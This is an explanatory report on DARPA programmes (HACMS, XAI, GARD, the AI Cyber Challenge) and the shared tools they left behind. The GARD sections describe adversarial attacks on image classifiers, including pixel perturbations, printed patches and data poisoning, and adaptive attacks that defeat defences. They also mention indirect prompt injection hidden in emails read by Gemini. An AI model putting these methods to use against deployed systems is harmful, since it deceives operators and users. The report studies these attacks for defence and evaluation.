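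In the Institute of Medicine's *Informatics Needs and Challenges in Cancer Research* (2012), Masys compared caBIG with two research tools that had spread quickly, REDCap and i2b2. REDCap lets a research team set up its own database and forms, so it is useful even to a single team from the start. Masys had worked at Vanderbilt University, where REDCap began, but the comparison is still good. Masys advised funders to release software that solves a real problem within 12 months of adoption, begin with a few advanced sites, and decide in advance when to stop a failing project. For data sharing, Masys suggested starting with people who already need each other's data, such as researchers who study rare gene variants.

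The institute's attempt to buy one commercial system for all its clinical trials supports that last suggestion. It chose Medidata's Rave, but Velos challenged the contract, and GAO twice ruled in Velos's favour. Roy Jones of the MD Anderson Cancer Center, who had led the committee that chose Velos there, told Goldberg that Rave made sense for the cooperative groups, networks of hospitals that each start perhaps 15 or 20 trials a year, but not for MD Anderson, which started about 1,000 studies a year and needed software to manage them from proposal to audit. The cooperative groups had recognised in 2005 that they needed a single system, because their trials already combined patients from many hospitals. The institute began introducing Rave to all of them in April 2011, a month after the board accepted the report on caBIG, and Masys said the following year that Rave served them well.

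## HACMS: verified software from several DARPA teams on one helicopter

DARPA ran High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) from 2012 to 2017 to find out whether formal verification could protect vehicles from hacking. Unlike caBIG, HACMS gave its teams a concrete joint task from the start. Several teams wrote software for the same vehicles, and hired attackers then tried to take the vehicles over. The UK's Safeguarded AI programme cites HACMS as its precedent.

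Vehicles at the time were easy to hack. According to *The HACMS program* (2017), by Kathleen Fisher, John Launchbury and Raymond Richards, researchers showed in 2011 that they could replace all the software in a car without touching it. One of their methods was to hide an attack in a song that played normally on a computer but took control of the car's CD player. The paper is an insiders' account, since all three had managed HACMS.

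### Paying for integration from the start

At DARPA's *High Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) Proposers' Day* (2012), a briefing for possible contractors, Fisher divided the work into five areas. Vehicle makers would provide the vehicles and explain how they worked. Other teams would develop verified software for operating systems and for control systems. Integrators would combine the results, and a red team of professional attackers would test them. The program had three 18-month phases, each ending with a red-team test.

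DARPA did not plan to rank the HACMS teams or drop any of them. This could work because most of the teams were making different parts, such as an operating system and a programming language, rather than competing versions of the same part. It would not have worked for choosing one language from four. The HACMS teams had to agree only on how their parts connected, which required much less agreement than merging Chapel, X10 and Fortress would have.

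The integrators had to combine verified components so that the whole vehicle was secure, and to build a "workbench", a single application in which an engineer could use every team's tools. Military & Aerospace Electronics (2012) reported that DARPA wanted the programme to produce publicly available tools.

Rockwell Collins, an aircraft electronics company now called Collins Aerospace, led the air team, according to a company announcement republished by World Defense Review (2012). The research institute SRI International was the integrator for the ground team, which worked on a Cadillac and a small robot called the Landshark. SRI's *HACMS Ground Team Integration* (Rushby, 2012) observes that researchers usually connect several verification tools with improvised code, and that others can rarely repeat the result. SRI addressed this with the Evidential Tool Bus, which recorded what each tool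 had proved and combined these claims into an argument about the whole vehicle. A team typically wrote about a dozen lines of Python to connect a tool, and did not have to adopt anyone else's logic or file format.

### What each team contributed

The most important part, seL4, already existed. It is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls access to memory and to the rest of the machine. An Australian research group, first called NICTA and later Data61, had written it and proved that its roughly 10,000 lines of C do what their specification requires. According to Fisher and colleagues, DARPA would probably not have funded HACMS without seL4 and CompCert, a verified compiler.

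The software company Galois created Ivory, a language for writing control software. Ivory compiles to C but leaves out the features that let a program write to the wrong part of memory, a mistake that hackers often exploit. Rockwell Collins and the University of Minnesota built tools for analysing a system's architecture, meaning its components and their connections, using an existing modelling language called AADL. One tool, AGREE, checks whether the whole system will meet a requirement if every component meets its own contract. The team used it to check that the helicopter would ignore orders from a ground station without enough authority.

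Carnegie Mellon University worked on controllers. Its tools could prove that a robot would stop before hitting an obstacle, then generate code to check that the running robot behaved as the proof assumed. The university's *High-Assurance SPIRAL* (2017) counts the use of these tools by Boeing and the research company HRL as successful technology transfer, but both companies were also HACMS contractors.

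The air team joined its parts through the AADL model, as Cofer, Gacek and colleagues describe in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*. A program called Trusted Build used the model to generate the operating system's settings and the code that connected the components. The model was a stricter common interface than most because the engineers built the final software directly from it.

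DARPA paired each restricted vehicle with an open one. The air team developed its methods on a small commercial quadcopter that every researcher could examine. Boeing then applied them to its Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly itself or carry a pilot. Only researchers with links to Boeing could work on the helicopter's code.

### How verified and unverified software shared a computer

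Both aircraft had a flight computer, which kept them in the air, and a mission computer, which talked to the ground and ran extras such as a camera. The team did not try to verify all of this software. It used seL4 to separate the parts that mattered for security from the parts that did not. On the quadcopter's mission computer, the main connections looked like this:

```text
ground radio <--> encryption component <--> link to flight computer
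                          ^
                          |
                          v
                Linux virtual machine
                  (camera and Wi-Fi)
```

A virtual machine is a simulated computer that runs its own operating system, in this case ordinary, unverified Linux. Without the separation, an attacker who took over the camera software might have been able to send commands to the flight computer.

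Under seL4, a program can use a piece of memory or a communication channel only if it holds a "capability" for it, a reference that also lists what the holder may do. The Linux machine has a capability for sending messages to the encryption component, but none for the link to the flight computer. If an attacker takes control of Linux and tries to use that link, the kernel blocks the attempt. The attacker can still send bad data to the encryption component, but that component forwards only properly authenticated commands.

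This argument depends on the kernel always enforcing the separation, and its developers proved that it does. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* describes proofs that no component can gain more authority than the system's access policy gives it, or change data that the policy doesn't allow it to change. The engineers could therefore concentrate on the encryption component and leave Linux as it was.

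The policy also has to match the diagram. While the quadcopter is running, the kernel tracks tens of thousands of capabilities and the objects they refer to, and one wrong setting could open a path between components. The kernel team's CAmkES software therefore generates the settings from a description of the components, along with a proof that the settings match the description.

### Rebuilding the helicopter in stages

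Boeing's original mission software was 87,000 lines of C++ running on Linux. In phase 1, the engineers put all of it, Linux included, into one virtual machine on top of seL4. This added no security by itself, since everything was still in one compartment, but it gave them a foundation for dividing the software up.

In phase 2, they moved the critical functions out of Linux. They rewrote part of the mission software in Ivory and added authentication components, but left the camera software in its virtual machine. The helicopter flew with the new software 18 months earlier than planned, and the safety pilot noticed no difference in how it handled. In phase 3, Boeing replaced some of the flight computer's control software with Ivory code.

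Engineers from Boeing's defence business and its research division did most of this work, with some help from the researchers who had invented the methods. This is good evidence that engineers who had not invented the methods could use them, but weaker evidence that they could have done so without the inventors available to help.

### What the attackers could and could not do

Draper Laboratory's *The Fracture Project* (2017) is the red team's final report. Draper, a non-profit engineering company, led the team. Assured Information Security carried out most of the attacks, and Oxford University contributed tools for analysing code.

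| Test | What the attackers had | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original aircraft | Source code, documents and the aircraft | Six weeks | Took over the quadcopter in flight; broke into the helicopter within an hour |
| Quadcopter, end of phase 1 | All code and design documents; remote attacks only | Six weeks | Could not break in |
| Both aircraft, end of phase 2 | The same, plus full control of the Linux virtual machine | Six weeks | Could not get out of the virtual machine or disrupt the flight |
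| Helicopter, February 2017 | Malicious camera software and an infected USB device on board | In flight | Compromised some subsystems, but the helicopter flew safely |

In the first test, the attackers connected to the flying quadcopter, commanded it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and flew the quadcopter themselves. After phase 2, they had a much better starting position because they already had access to Linux. They destroyed the quadcopter's camera software in flight, but everything it needed to fly kept working.

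The tests were demanding because the red team had the complete source code, which real attackers seldom get, and attended design meetings. But it was one team with limited time, and the rules excluded physical attacks, hardware attacks and radio jamming. Hackers at the DEF CON convention also failed to take over the quadcopter when DARPA invited them to try in 2021, according to seL4's website.

DARPA's *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems* (2025) goes further and states that the helicopter system has "yet to be successfully hacked". Draper's more cautious report credits the teams with "an unprecedented level of security against many important classes of attack", but adds that vulnerabilities remained in the final vehicles. The teams had fixed many others that assessments found during the programme.

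Some of the remaining problems were in the specifications. The red team got one of the aircraft to violate its geofence, the boundary it was supposed to stay inside, because the specification did not match what people wanted from a geofence. The team also made a ground vehicle crash into obstacles because the model of the vehicle's braking was poor.

An invented example shows how this can happen. A robot moving at speed v and braking at rate b needs a distance of v²/(2b) to stop. Suppose it travels at 4 metres per second and its specification assumes braking of 4 metres per second squared. The verified program then brakes when an obstacle is 2 metres away. If the real brakes manage only half that rate, the robot needs 4 metres and hits the obstacle, even though the proof contains no mistake.

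Other problems came from communications, which DARPA had largely ruled out of scope early on, and from people misusing the tools. Draper found that non-experts could overestimate the guarantees they had. This qualifies the good news about Boeing's engineers, because someone can get a verification tool to run without understanding what it has proved.

Draper's findings are consistent with the claims made for the proofs. In the final verified components, the red team found no memory corruption and no failure of the separation between components. The proofs eliminated the kinds of bug they covered, so the attackers had to look for other kinds of weakness.

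### What nobody verified

Much of the helicopter's software was never verified. The flight computer kept VxWorks, a commercial operating system, because of its hardware. The team accepted this because the mission computer stood between the flight computer and the outside world. The networking component was ordinary C code, and most of Trusted Build was unverified too. Ivory guaranteed that code was free of memory errors, but not that it behaved correctly. The researchers did prove some smaller pieces fully correct against their specifications, including the helicopter's geofencing software.

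No single proof covered the whole helicopter. The argument connecting the kernel's guarantees to the aircraft's security was partly informal and assumed that the hardware worked correctly. The kernel proofs also had gaps. *Making the Software TCB Trustworthy* (2019), a set of slides on seL4, lists the kernel's start-up code, the simplified treatment of memory caches, and timing channels, which let one program learn about another from how long operations take.

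### The effort involved

Designing and writing seL4 took about two person-years. Proving it correct took another 11, and its developers spent nine more improving their proof tools. The proof is about 480,000 lines long, or 48 lines for each line of C. Heiser (2020), one of the kernel's developers, put the cost at about $400 per line of code, compared with $1,000 for INTEGRITY, a commercial high-security kernel, and $100–150 for an older, unverified relative of seL4. So verification was expensive for ordinary software but perhaps not for high-security software.

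Other people can use the kernel without repeating this work, but they have to design their own system around it and verify any other component they rely on. Few people have the training to do this. Fisher and colleagues cite a 2006 estimate of fewer than 5,000 formal methods experts worldwide. DARPA's 2025 paper still lists the need for expertise and unpolished tools among the drawbacks.

### Who used the results

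During phase 3, HACMS researchers studied how their methods might help with other military systems, including ground robots, self-driving trucks, ship controls, weapon networks and satellites. Each study produced a report, and some included a working demonstration on part of the system. In *DARPA's HACMS Program*, Fisher notes that Congress later directed the Defense Department to study tools from HACMS and similar programmes. This shows political interest, but requiring a study is a much weaker commitment than requiring the department to use the tools.

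seL4 did get into products. UNSW's *Trustworthy Systems*, a page about the kernel's research group, reports that several defence forces use AltaCrypt, a secure communication device from the Australian company Penten. It also reports that the German company HENSOLDT Cyber was developing products based on the kernel. The group is advertising its own work here, but these are at least users outside the HACMS teams.

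Work on seL4 also continued after CSIRO, the Australian research agency that contained Data61, stopped supporting the kernel's developers in 2021. They had released the kernel as open-source software in July 2014, and in 2020 they helped set up the seL4 Foundation, under the Linux Foundation, to look after it. The group continued at the University of New South Wales (UNSW), and some of its leading members founded a company, Proofcraft, that maintains and extends the proofs.

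DARPA kept paying to make the methods easier to use, next through a programme called Cyber Assured Systems Engineering (CASE). Darren Cofer, who had worked on the air team at Rockwell Collins, described it in *Cyber Assured Systems Engineering* (2022). Engineers again built systems directly from AADL models and put old code in virtual machines. The current programme, described in DARPA's *PROVERS*, is developing tools to guide ordinary software engineers and to reduce the work of repairing proofs when code changes.

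Collins leads one PROVERS project, INSPECTA. Its partners include Proofcraft and several universities, according to Trustworthy Systems' *Industrial Scale Proof Engineering for Critical Trustworthy Applications (INSPECTA)*. In slides from Collins Aerospace (2025), the team reported running the company's multi-drone coordination software, unmodified, in a virtual machine on seL4. The test was a simulation that included real hardware. This resembles the first stage of the helicopter project a decade earlier, though on a commercial product. Slides from Collins Aerospace (2026) propose using language models to write higher-level specifications that people can inspect more easily. That might help with the weakness Draper found, if the people checking the specifications notice what is missing.

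Progress has been slow. DARPA's 2025 paper describes tools that could secure nearly all of the Defense Department's systems. But Cofer wrote in the abstract of a July 2026 talk (CAV, *Formal Reasoning for Compositional Systems Engineering (FORCE)*, 2026) that although large technology companies already use formal methods at scale, barriers to adoption remain at defence and aerospace companies. Cofer's team is paid to remove those barriers, but it also works inside one of those companies.

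### Is one helicopter shared infrastructure?

The secure helicopter is not a tool that other people can use, because Boeing's code is proprietary and a company with a different aircraft would need its own architecture model, specifications and integration work. Outsiders also lack the contractual reason that the HACMS teams had to use each other's software.

The programme's defenders can reply that the helicopter was a way to test the tools, not the end product. The air team published its models, software and tools, and versions of the technology ran on ground robots and trucks. Building a real aircraft gave the teams a deadline and exposed problems that a joint design on paper could have hidden. Boeing's part in the work also showed that methods used on an open research vehicle could be applied to a restricted military one.

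This reply works well for seL4, which outsiders can use without adopting the rest of the HACMS software. HACMS helped make the kernel practical, though it did not create it. Trustworthy Systems' *SMACCM*, the kernel team's page on the project, records new drivers in 2013 and support for virtual machines on the helicopter platform in March 2014. The reply is weaker for the architecture tools, because their development continued largely through further DARPA contracts, several of them with the same company.

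The HACMS record is weakest for the workbench, which was supposed to be the shared product. Carnegie Mellon's team built plug-ins for it, but Fisher and colleagues do not mention the workbench in their 2017 account, and nine years later DARPA was still paying for tools that ordinary engineers could use. The red team's test at the end of every phase gave the integrators a reason to make the vehicles secure. A comparable test for the workbench would have been to give it to engineers outside the programme and see whether they could build something secure with it.

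## XAI and GARD: DARPA's toolkits for explainable and attack-resistant AI

As HACMS was ending, DARPA began the first of two AI programmes that were also supposed to leave public tools behind. Explainable AI (XAI), which started in May 2017, funded systems that could explain their decisions to the people relying on them. Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), announced in February 2019, funded defences against inputs crafted to fool a model.

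XAI combined its teams' software into a toolkit only at the end of the programme. GARD paid one team to build a testbed (software that runs the same tests on everyone's work) while the other teams were still developing their defences. Much of the research in both programmes was on neural networks that classify images, so the technical results belong to an earlier period of AI.

### Eleven ways to explain a decision

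By 2016 neural networks performed better than older kinds of AI, but it was hard to see how they reached their answers. Gunning and Aha report in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* that DARPA paid 11 teams to develop ways for AI to explain its answers. Five worked on helping analysts sort through images, video and text, three worked on autonomous systems such as drones and game-playing programs, and three worked on both. A twelfth team, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, studied the psychology of explanation.

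DARPA set out three broad strategies. A team could alter a neural network to make its internal features easier to interpret, use a different kind of model that people could read directly, or treat the model as a black box and infer an explanation from how its answers changed. The teams' projects within these strategies had little in common. Raytheon BBN matched individual neurons to concepts such as wheels and handlebars, so that its system could explain why it had labelled something a bicycle. Rutgers University selected the training examples that would best teach a user how the model decided. Oregon State University built a display for browsing thousands of decisions by an agent in a strategy game.

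DARPA kept all 11 teams to the end of the program because it wanted to offer future developers a range of options. It therefore never had to decide which approach was best.

### Testing the explanations on people

The Naval Research Laboratory evaluated the programme. An explanation is useful only if it helps somebody, so the teams had to run experiments with human users. The plan was to compare people using a system with full explanations, partial explanations or none, and people using a standard system that could not explain itself. The experimenters measured how satisfied the users were, how well they predicted what the system would do, how well they did their task, and whether they trusted the system when they should.

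The teams shared these measures, but in the first phase each team chose its own test problem. One might test its explanations on an Atari game and another on questions about photographs. Such experiments can show that a particular explanation helped, but they can't rank the 11 methods.

About 12,700 people had taken part by July 2021, according to slides by Turek, in *Explainable AI (XAI)*, who was presenting the programme for DARPA. Researchers guided 1,900 of them through the experiments, and the rest worked alone, often online. The main findings were:

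- People preferred systems that explained their decisions.
- Explanations improved people's performance only when the task was hard enough for them to need help.
- Explanations helped more when the AI was wrong, and were especially valuable in unusual cases.
- An explanation that took a lot of effort to interpret could make people do worse.
- Letting users give the system advice raised their trust much more than explanations alone.

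The last finding, from work on self-driving cars at the University of California, Berkeley, needs some caution because more trust is an improvement only if the system is trustworthy. In another study, radiologists looked at examples that Rutgers and GE Healthcare had selected to explain an algorithm for spotting collapsed lungs. The radiologists predicted the algorithm's answer better than they identified the condition. They had learned how the algorithm behaved, which is different from learning to make better diagnoses.

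The human studies are probably XAI's most valuable result. MIT Lincoln Laboratory later found that researchers who publish explanation methods often do not test them on people. But *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, And Bad Mental Models*, a retrospective by one XAI team, concluded that explanations "need to be highly tailored to their scenario". If that is right, a general-purpose toolkit can provide only part of what each scenario requires.

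### Collecting the code at the end

The XAI teams were due to deliver their software libraries in the programme's last months. Kitware, a software company that had worked on Berkeley's team, put together the Explainable AI Toolkit (XAITK), which Hu, Tunison and colleagues introduced in *XAITK* (2021) as the programme finished. The toolkit's website describes two parts, "a searchable repository of independent contributions" and a more integrated software framework. The contributions cover both of the programme's problem areas, and each comes with a licence its contributor chose.

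A searchable repository makes research code easier to find, which helps people who want to check or repeat an experiment. It is much less convenient for people who want to use several methods. Comparing three methods may mean installing three sets of supporting software and converting the same pictures into three formats. When the supporting software changes, each author has to repair their own method, and one who has finished a doctorate and moved on probably will not.

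Kitware's later package, xaitk-saliency, solves this problem for one kind of explanation, the saliency map, which shows which parts of a picture most affected a model's answer. Suppose a model is 90 per cent confident that a photograph shows a cat. Covering the cat's ears lowers its confidence to 40 per cent, while covering the sofa lowers it only to 88 per cent, so the ears evidently mattered a lot and the sofa hardly at all. Repeating this with many different masks gives a map of the whole picture.

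Hu, Tunison and colleagues (2023), in *Xaitk-Saliency*, split the procedure into two steps with a fixed interface for each. In simplified form:

```python
masks  = perturb(image)                          # step 1: choose what to hide
scores = [model(hide(image, m)) for m in masks]
heat   = generate(model(image), scores, masks)   # step 2: build the map
```

The package offered four versions of the first step, including a sliding window and random grids, and separate versions of the second step for classifying a picture, detecting objects in it and finding similar pictures. A researcher with a new way of hiding parts of a picture has to write only the first step and can reuse the existing code for the second. The package works with models from any major machine-learning framework because it uses only their inputs and outputs.

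This common interface covers only a small part of the XAI portfolio. The 2023 version had five methods, the oldest dating from 2014, before the programme began. They fitted together because they all work by hiding part of the input and checking the model's output. Raytheon BBN's neuron-labelling method would have needed access to the model's internals. Hu and colleagues acknowledged that such methods would be harder to put behind one interface, because machine-learning frameworks handle internal calculations differently.

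In one example from the paper, two models for finding objects in drone photographs had fairly similar average precision scores, 30.8 and 25.9. The package's saliency maps showed that one recognised pedestrians mainly by their heads and feet, and the other by their torsos. A tester might use this to guess which model would fail when a wall hides people's legs. But saliency maps can also mislead, and Hu and colleagues left open whether a good-looking map indicates a model that will cope with new data.

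The Air Force and DARPA paid for the work described in the 2023 paper. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office then paid for an extension, XAITK-JATIC, under its JATIC programme for testing AI. The library therefore had a paying customer after XAI ended, which most of the separate contributions probably lacked.

### GARD's shared scoreboard

An attacker who knows how an image classifier works can calculate how its answer would change if each pixel became slightly lighter or darker, then shift each one slightly in whichever direction does more to mislead the model. The picture may look the same to a person, but the model may now mistake a stop sign for something else. Attackers can also stick a printed, patterned patch on a real object or tamper with a model's training data.

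GARD's managers planned from the start to measure defences against such attacks in the same way. DARPA (2019) listed a new testbed among the programme's three objectives when it announced GARD. The call for proposals, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (DARPA, 2019), sought many teams to work on theory and defences and a single team to build the testbed. An organisation could not do both, so no team would evaluate its own work. A government evaluator would devise the test scenarios, and the testbed team would supply the attacks.

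The call also defined two scores. Let N be the model's accuracy when nobody attacks it, P its accuracy under attack without a defence, B its accuracy under attack with an existing defence, and M its accuracy under attack with the new one. Then

$$\text{DFOM} = \frac{M-P}{N-P} \qquad\qquad \text{DIBD} = \frac{M-P}{B-P}$$

The first score is the share of the lost accuracy that the new defence recovers, and the second is its gain divided by the existing defence's gain. Suppose an attack cuts accuracy from 90 to 10 per cent, the existing defence brings it back to 30 and the new one to 50. The new defence recovers 40 of the 80 lost points, so its first score is 0.5, and because the existing defence recovers only 20, its second score is 2.

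For images, DARPA wanted the first score to be above 0.3 and the second above 1.3 after one year, rising to above 0.95 and 3 by the end of the fourth year. In this example, a team would have to restore accuracy to more than 86 per cent to meet the final goals. For sound and video, the final goal for the second score was above 100. A defence can hardly recover more accuracy than the attack took away, so a team could exceed 100 only if the existing defence recovered less than 1 per cent of the loss. DARPA's web page for the programme, *GARD*, lists the resulting tools but no final scores against these goals.

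### How Armory made results comparable

Two Six Technologies, a defence contractor, built the testbed, Armory. Each test had a configuration file that specified the model, data, attack and defence. Armory ran the test inside a container, so another team could repeat it with the same supporting software. For one scenario, Armory's documentation limited the attacker's patch to a quarter of the picture and listed the types of attack and the measurements in advance. New versions came out for successive rounds of testing. Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of armory-testbed* lists one as "Armory 0.18.1 for Eval 7".

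Armory relied on the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), a library that IBM had already started, for its attacks. ART covers attacks that fool a trained model, corrupt its training data, copy the model or extract private information from it, along with defences against them. Because Armory required every attack and defence to follow ART's format, a tester could swap one for another without rewriting the rest. GARD's manager, Bruce Draper, said on the Open Source Initiative's podcast *How to secure AI systems* that the programme had about 15 partners, and that ART was for people who build AI systems and Armory for people who test them.

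The early results were discouraging. Armory's *xView Object Detection Baseline Evaluation* (2021) tested a reference defence on a model that finds objects in overhead images. The scores are average precision, so higher is better:

| Attack | Patch size in pixels | No defence | Reference defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.284 | 0.232 |
| Masked PGD | 50 × 50 | 0.142 | 0.139 |
| Masked PGD | 75 × 75 | 0.071 | 0.094 |
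| Masked PGD | 100 × 100 | 0.076 | 0.092 |
| Robust DPatch | 50 × 50 | 0.193 | 0.184 |
| Robust DPatch | 75 × 75 | 0.184 | 0.146 |
| Robust DPatch | 100 × 100 | 0.173 | 0.165 |

The defence made the model worse when nobody was attacking it, and helped against only two of the six attacks. In another scenario, Armory's *Dapricot Baseline Evaluation*, one attack succeeded 99 per cent of the time with or without the defence, and another succeeded slightly more often with it. Each test used only 100 examples, and the defences were existing ones that new defences had to beat, rather than the GARD teams' own. The results also exposed a flaw in DARPA's second score. If the existing defence doesn't help, the score divides by zero, and if it does harm, a new defence that works gets a negative score.

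Still, anyone could see that the reference defence had failed and under what conditions. XAI's evaluation did not allow this kind of comparison because its teams had tested different systems on different tasks.

### Defences that failed under stronger testing

Comparable scores may be unreliable, because a defence can block a standard attack without making the model much harder to fool. For example, a defence might round every pixel to one of a few brightness levels. A tiny change to a pixel then usually has no effect, so an attack that relies on calculating the effects of tiny changes fails. But an attacker who knows about the rounding can calculate as though it were not there, and may fool the model as easily as before. Researchers call an attack designed to get past a particular defence an adaptive attack.

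Adaptive attacks broke most of the published defences that researchers examined. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) summarises the record. Carlini and Wagner evaded ten proposed methods for detecting attacks. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, found that seven only made the calculations useful to an attacker harder to do, and got around all seven. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) broke thirteen more. It argued that their inventors had not tested them hard enough, but stressed that the ideas behind them might still have merit. These defences came from the field in general, not specifically from GARD.

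This limits how much a common testbed can establish. Running the same attacks on every defence makes the scores comparable, but the strongest attack is likely to differ for each defence. A team could score well by stopping only the attacks in the library.

DARPA partly anticipated this. It excluded research aimed only at particular attacks and required the testbed team to add new attacks as other researchers published them. But the call also barred the teams from developing novel attacks for their own research. Taken strictly, that rule would have discouraged them from testing their own defences properly. Google contributed a better answer to the programme, a set of deliberately flawed defences on which researchers could practise finding the flaws.

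The defences that survived adaptive attacks have serious limits. The best known, adversarial training, trains a model on attacked pictures as well as ordinary ones. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, it works poorly for large models, protects only against the kind of change used in training, and lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures. Other defences have a mathematical guarantee, but it usually covers only changes too small for a person to notice.

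### Which tools lasted

In December 2021, about halfway through GARD, DARPA publicly released Armory, ART, Google's flawed defences and a set of test images (DARPA, 2021). This gave outsiders two years to adopt the tools while DARPA was still funding them.

Few people seem to have taken up Armory. The *armory-testbed* entry in Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, lists 45 releases and 2,030 changes to the code by 27 contributors. About 80 per cent of the changes came from what appear to be Two Six addresses. By mid-2025 nobody had changed the code for at least a year, and people or automated systems were downloading it about 227 times a month. The index lists only one other public project that depended on it.

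According to a notice on Armory, everyone outside GARD should now use its successor, armory-library, which Two Six had made easier to combine with other software. A March 2026 page from Ecosyste.ms shows that only 18 users had bookmarked armory-library and that it had last been changed eight months earlier. Development of both versions seems to have stopped or nearly stopped.

Armory's main users were people DARPA paid to take part in its evaluations. Once the evaluations ended, a researcher with a single model to test could use ART directly, without Armory's extra machinery. Rewriting Armory as an ordinary library addressed this problem, but by then GARD was nearly over and many researchers had turned to language models.

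ART has done better. It began outside GARD, and Draper told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the programme "made it better" (*DARPA's New Public Tools Teach AI Developers to Defend Against Attacks*). The LF AI & Data Foundation, a home for open-source AI projects, now hosts it. IBM has also built HEART, an extension for military uses such as drones and surveillance, according to *Adversarial AI Testing & Evaluation* (2025). Like ART, seL4 and caBIG's GenePattern existed before the programmes that improved them.

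IBM made HEART with JATIC, the same Pentagon programme that paid to extend XAITK. This is evidence of demand, since a new customer chose both tools after the original programmes. It is weaker evidence of wide adoption, because each tool's own developers did the work under another defence contract. The two examples in Kitware's 2023 paper also came from Kitware.

GARD's early testbed therefore gave it better evidence than XAI had, but did not produce a longer-lasting tool. The parts that lasted were two libraries that a researcher could use alone, and both had a funder after their programme ended.

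### From image classifiers to language models

Attacks on images still matter because many language models accept pictures as well as text, and a tester can use ART to check the part of a system that classifies images. But the GARD scores are designed for cases where every input has a correct label and the attacker can change the input only slightly. A request to a chatbot may have many good answers, and an attacker can usually type anything. Deciding whether an attack worked may take a human judge or another model.

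Armory's successor can load newer models, but Armory's sample notebook tests a model that classifies food photographs. People who test language models and agents can now use frameworks built for this, such as Inspect.

Saliency maps could in principle work on text, since a tester can hide words as easily as parts of a picture. Hu and colleagues listed text as future work in 2023. The number of runs required is a bigger obstacle for agents. The code example in Hu and colleagues' paper makes 500 altered copies of one picture and runs the model on each. That is practical for a classifier that answers in a fraction of a second, but an agent may work on a task for hours, so 500 repeats would take a great deal of computing time. The results would also be hard to interpret, because the agent might take a different route each time even with nothing hidden.

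XAI's findings about people may have held up better than its software. Someone checking an agent's work still has limited attention, and an explanation is still most useful when the system is wrong. But participants in the program's studies mostly judged single decisions, so researchers would need to test whether the findings hold for long tasks.

GARD's field also showed that a defence should be tested with attacks tailored to it, a lesson that applies directly to agents. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes how Google tested defences for its Gemini models against instructions hidden in material the model reads, such as an email. It cites the 2020 work on image defences and criticises evaluations that use only fixed attacks. Google's testers instead designed their attacks around each defence.

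## The AI Cyber Challenge: seven bug-fixing systems and a framework to combine them

GARD's teams shared a testbed during the program. In the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), which DARPA ran from 2023 to 2025, the teams shared test problems and a way to submit answers, but each built everything else alone. After the contest, members of the winning team started combining the systems using a framework called OSS-CRS.

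DARPA wanted to protect open-source software, code that anyone may read and reuse, because critical services such as hospitals depend on it. Each team had to build a cyber reasoning system, a program that finds and repairs security flaws in other software without human help. A semifinal in August 2024 cut 42 teams to seven, and DARPA gave each finalist $2 million. Teams that accepted prize money had to release their systems as open source, according to the Open Source Security Foundation's podcast *What's in the SOSS?* (2026).

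### Points for finding and fixing flaws

The most detailed account of the contest is *SoK* by Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), who include members of several finalist teams and of a company that helped run the contest. The final, in August 2025, lasted about 143 hours. The organisers set 53 tasks based on open-source projects in C and Java, such as the file-transfer tool curl, and scored 48 of them. The scored tasks contained 63 planted flaws. The organisers wrote most of these themselves, modelling them on old bugs, so that an AI model could not reproduce the answer from its training data.

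Each team could spend $85,000 on Microsoft's Azure cloud and $50,000 on language models. Once the final began, nobody could touch their own system.

A system earned up to 2 points for proving a flaw by supplying an input that made the program crash or misbehave. A repair earned up to 6 points, because it saves a project's maintainers more work. Judging whether another tool's warning was genuine earned up to 1 point. Correctly linking the proof, repair and warning for one flaw earned up to 7 points, but a wrong link could lose as many. The points available for proofs, repairs and judgements fell over time, to half at the deadline.

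The organisers also reduced a team's score on a task if many of its submissions were wrong. If r is the share that were right, the examples Zhang and colleagues give fit a multiplier of

$$1-(1-r)^4$$

A team that was right 90 per cent of the time lost almost nothing, one that was right half the time lost about 6 per cent, and one that was right 40 per cent of the time lost 13 per cent. Teams could therefore make some bad guesses without losing much, but not a large number of them.

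| System | Team | Points for proofs | Points for repairs | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantis | Team Atlanta | 79.6 | 171.0 | 392.8 |
| Buttercup | Trail of Bits | 52.4 | 100.9 | 219.4 |
| RoboDuck | Theori | 54.3 | 101.6 | 210.7 |
| FuzzingBrain | All You Need Is a Fuzzing Brain | 52.3 | 68.8 | 153.7 |
| Artiphishell | Shellphish | 47.8 | 54.3 | 135.9 |
| BugBuster | 42-b3yond-6ug | 70.1 | 14.2 | 105.0 |
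| Lacrosse | Lacrosse | 1.5 | 4.9 | 9.6 |

Atlantis won largely because it kept running. The organisers released the tasks in seven phases, and their records show no activity from Buttercup after the third or from RoboDuck after the fourth. BugBuster came second on proofs, but a fault in the part that submitted its repairs ruined its score. Lacrosse produced more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw before it ran out of resources and crashed.

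Zhang and colleagues also tried much simpler tools on the same flaws. A fuzzer, which feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs until something breaks, found 34 of the 63 flaws. Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent running a model from February 2025, correctly repaired 33. These tools had an easier job because the researchers told the fuzzer where to look and gave Claude Code the proofs. The researchers still concluded that a system that reliably applied such basic techniques would have finished in the top three.

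The finalists found 22 flaws that the fuzzer missed, and Zhang and colleagues mainly credit language models. But the many failures are a reason for caution when combining such systems, since every added part can also fail. Artiphishell used the widest range of techniques and came fifth, and Zhang and colleagues thought its team had over-engineered it.

### The same tasks, seven different designs

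The tasks followed the format of OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continuously tests more than 1,000 open-source projects. Each project in this format comes with instructions for building it in a container, along with at least one harness, a small program that passes test data to the project's code. The harness for an image library, for example, might pass a string of bytes to the function that opens pictures. All the systems received tasks and returned results through the same contest interface.

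The organisers had standardised less of this for the semifinal, where preparing each project took a lot of work. But they had also made the teams run their systems in a tightly restricted environment. The final's tasks were more uniform, but the systems varied more because the organisers dropped that restriction and let each team set up its own machines on Azure.

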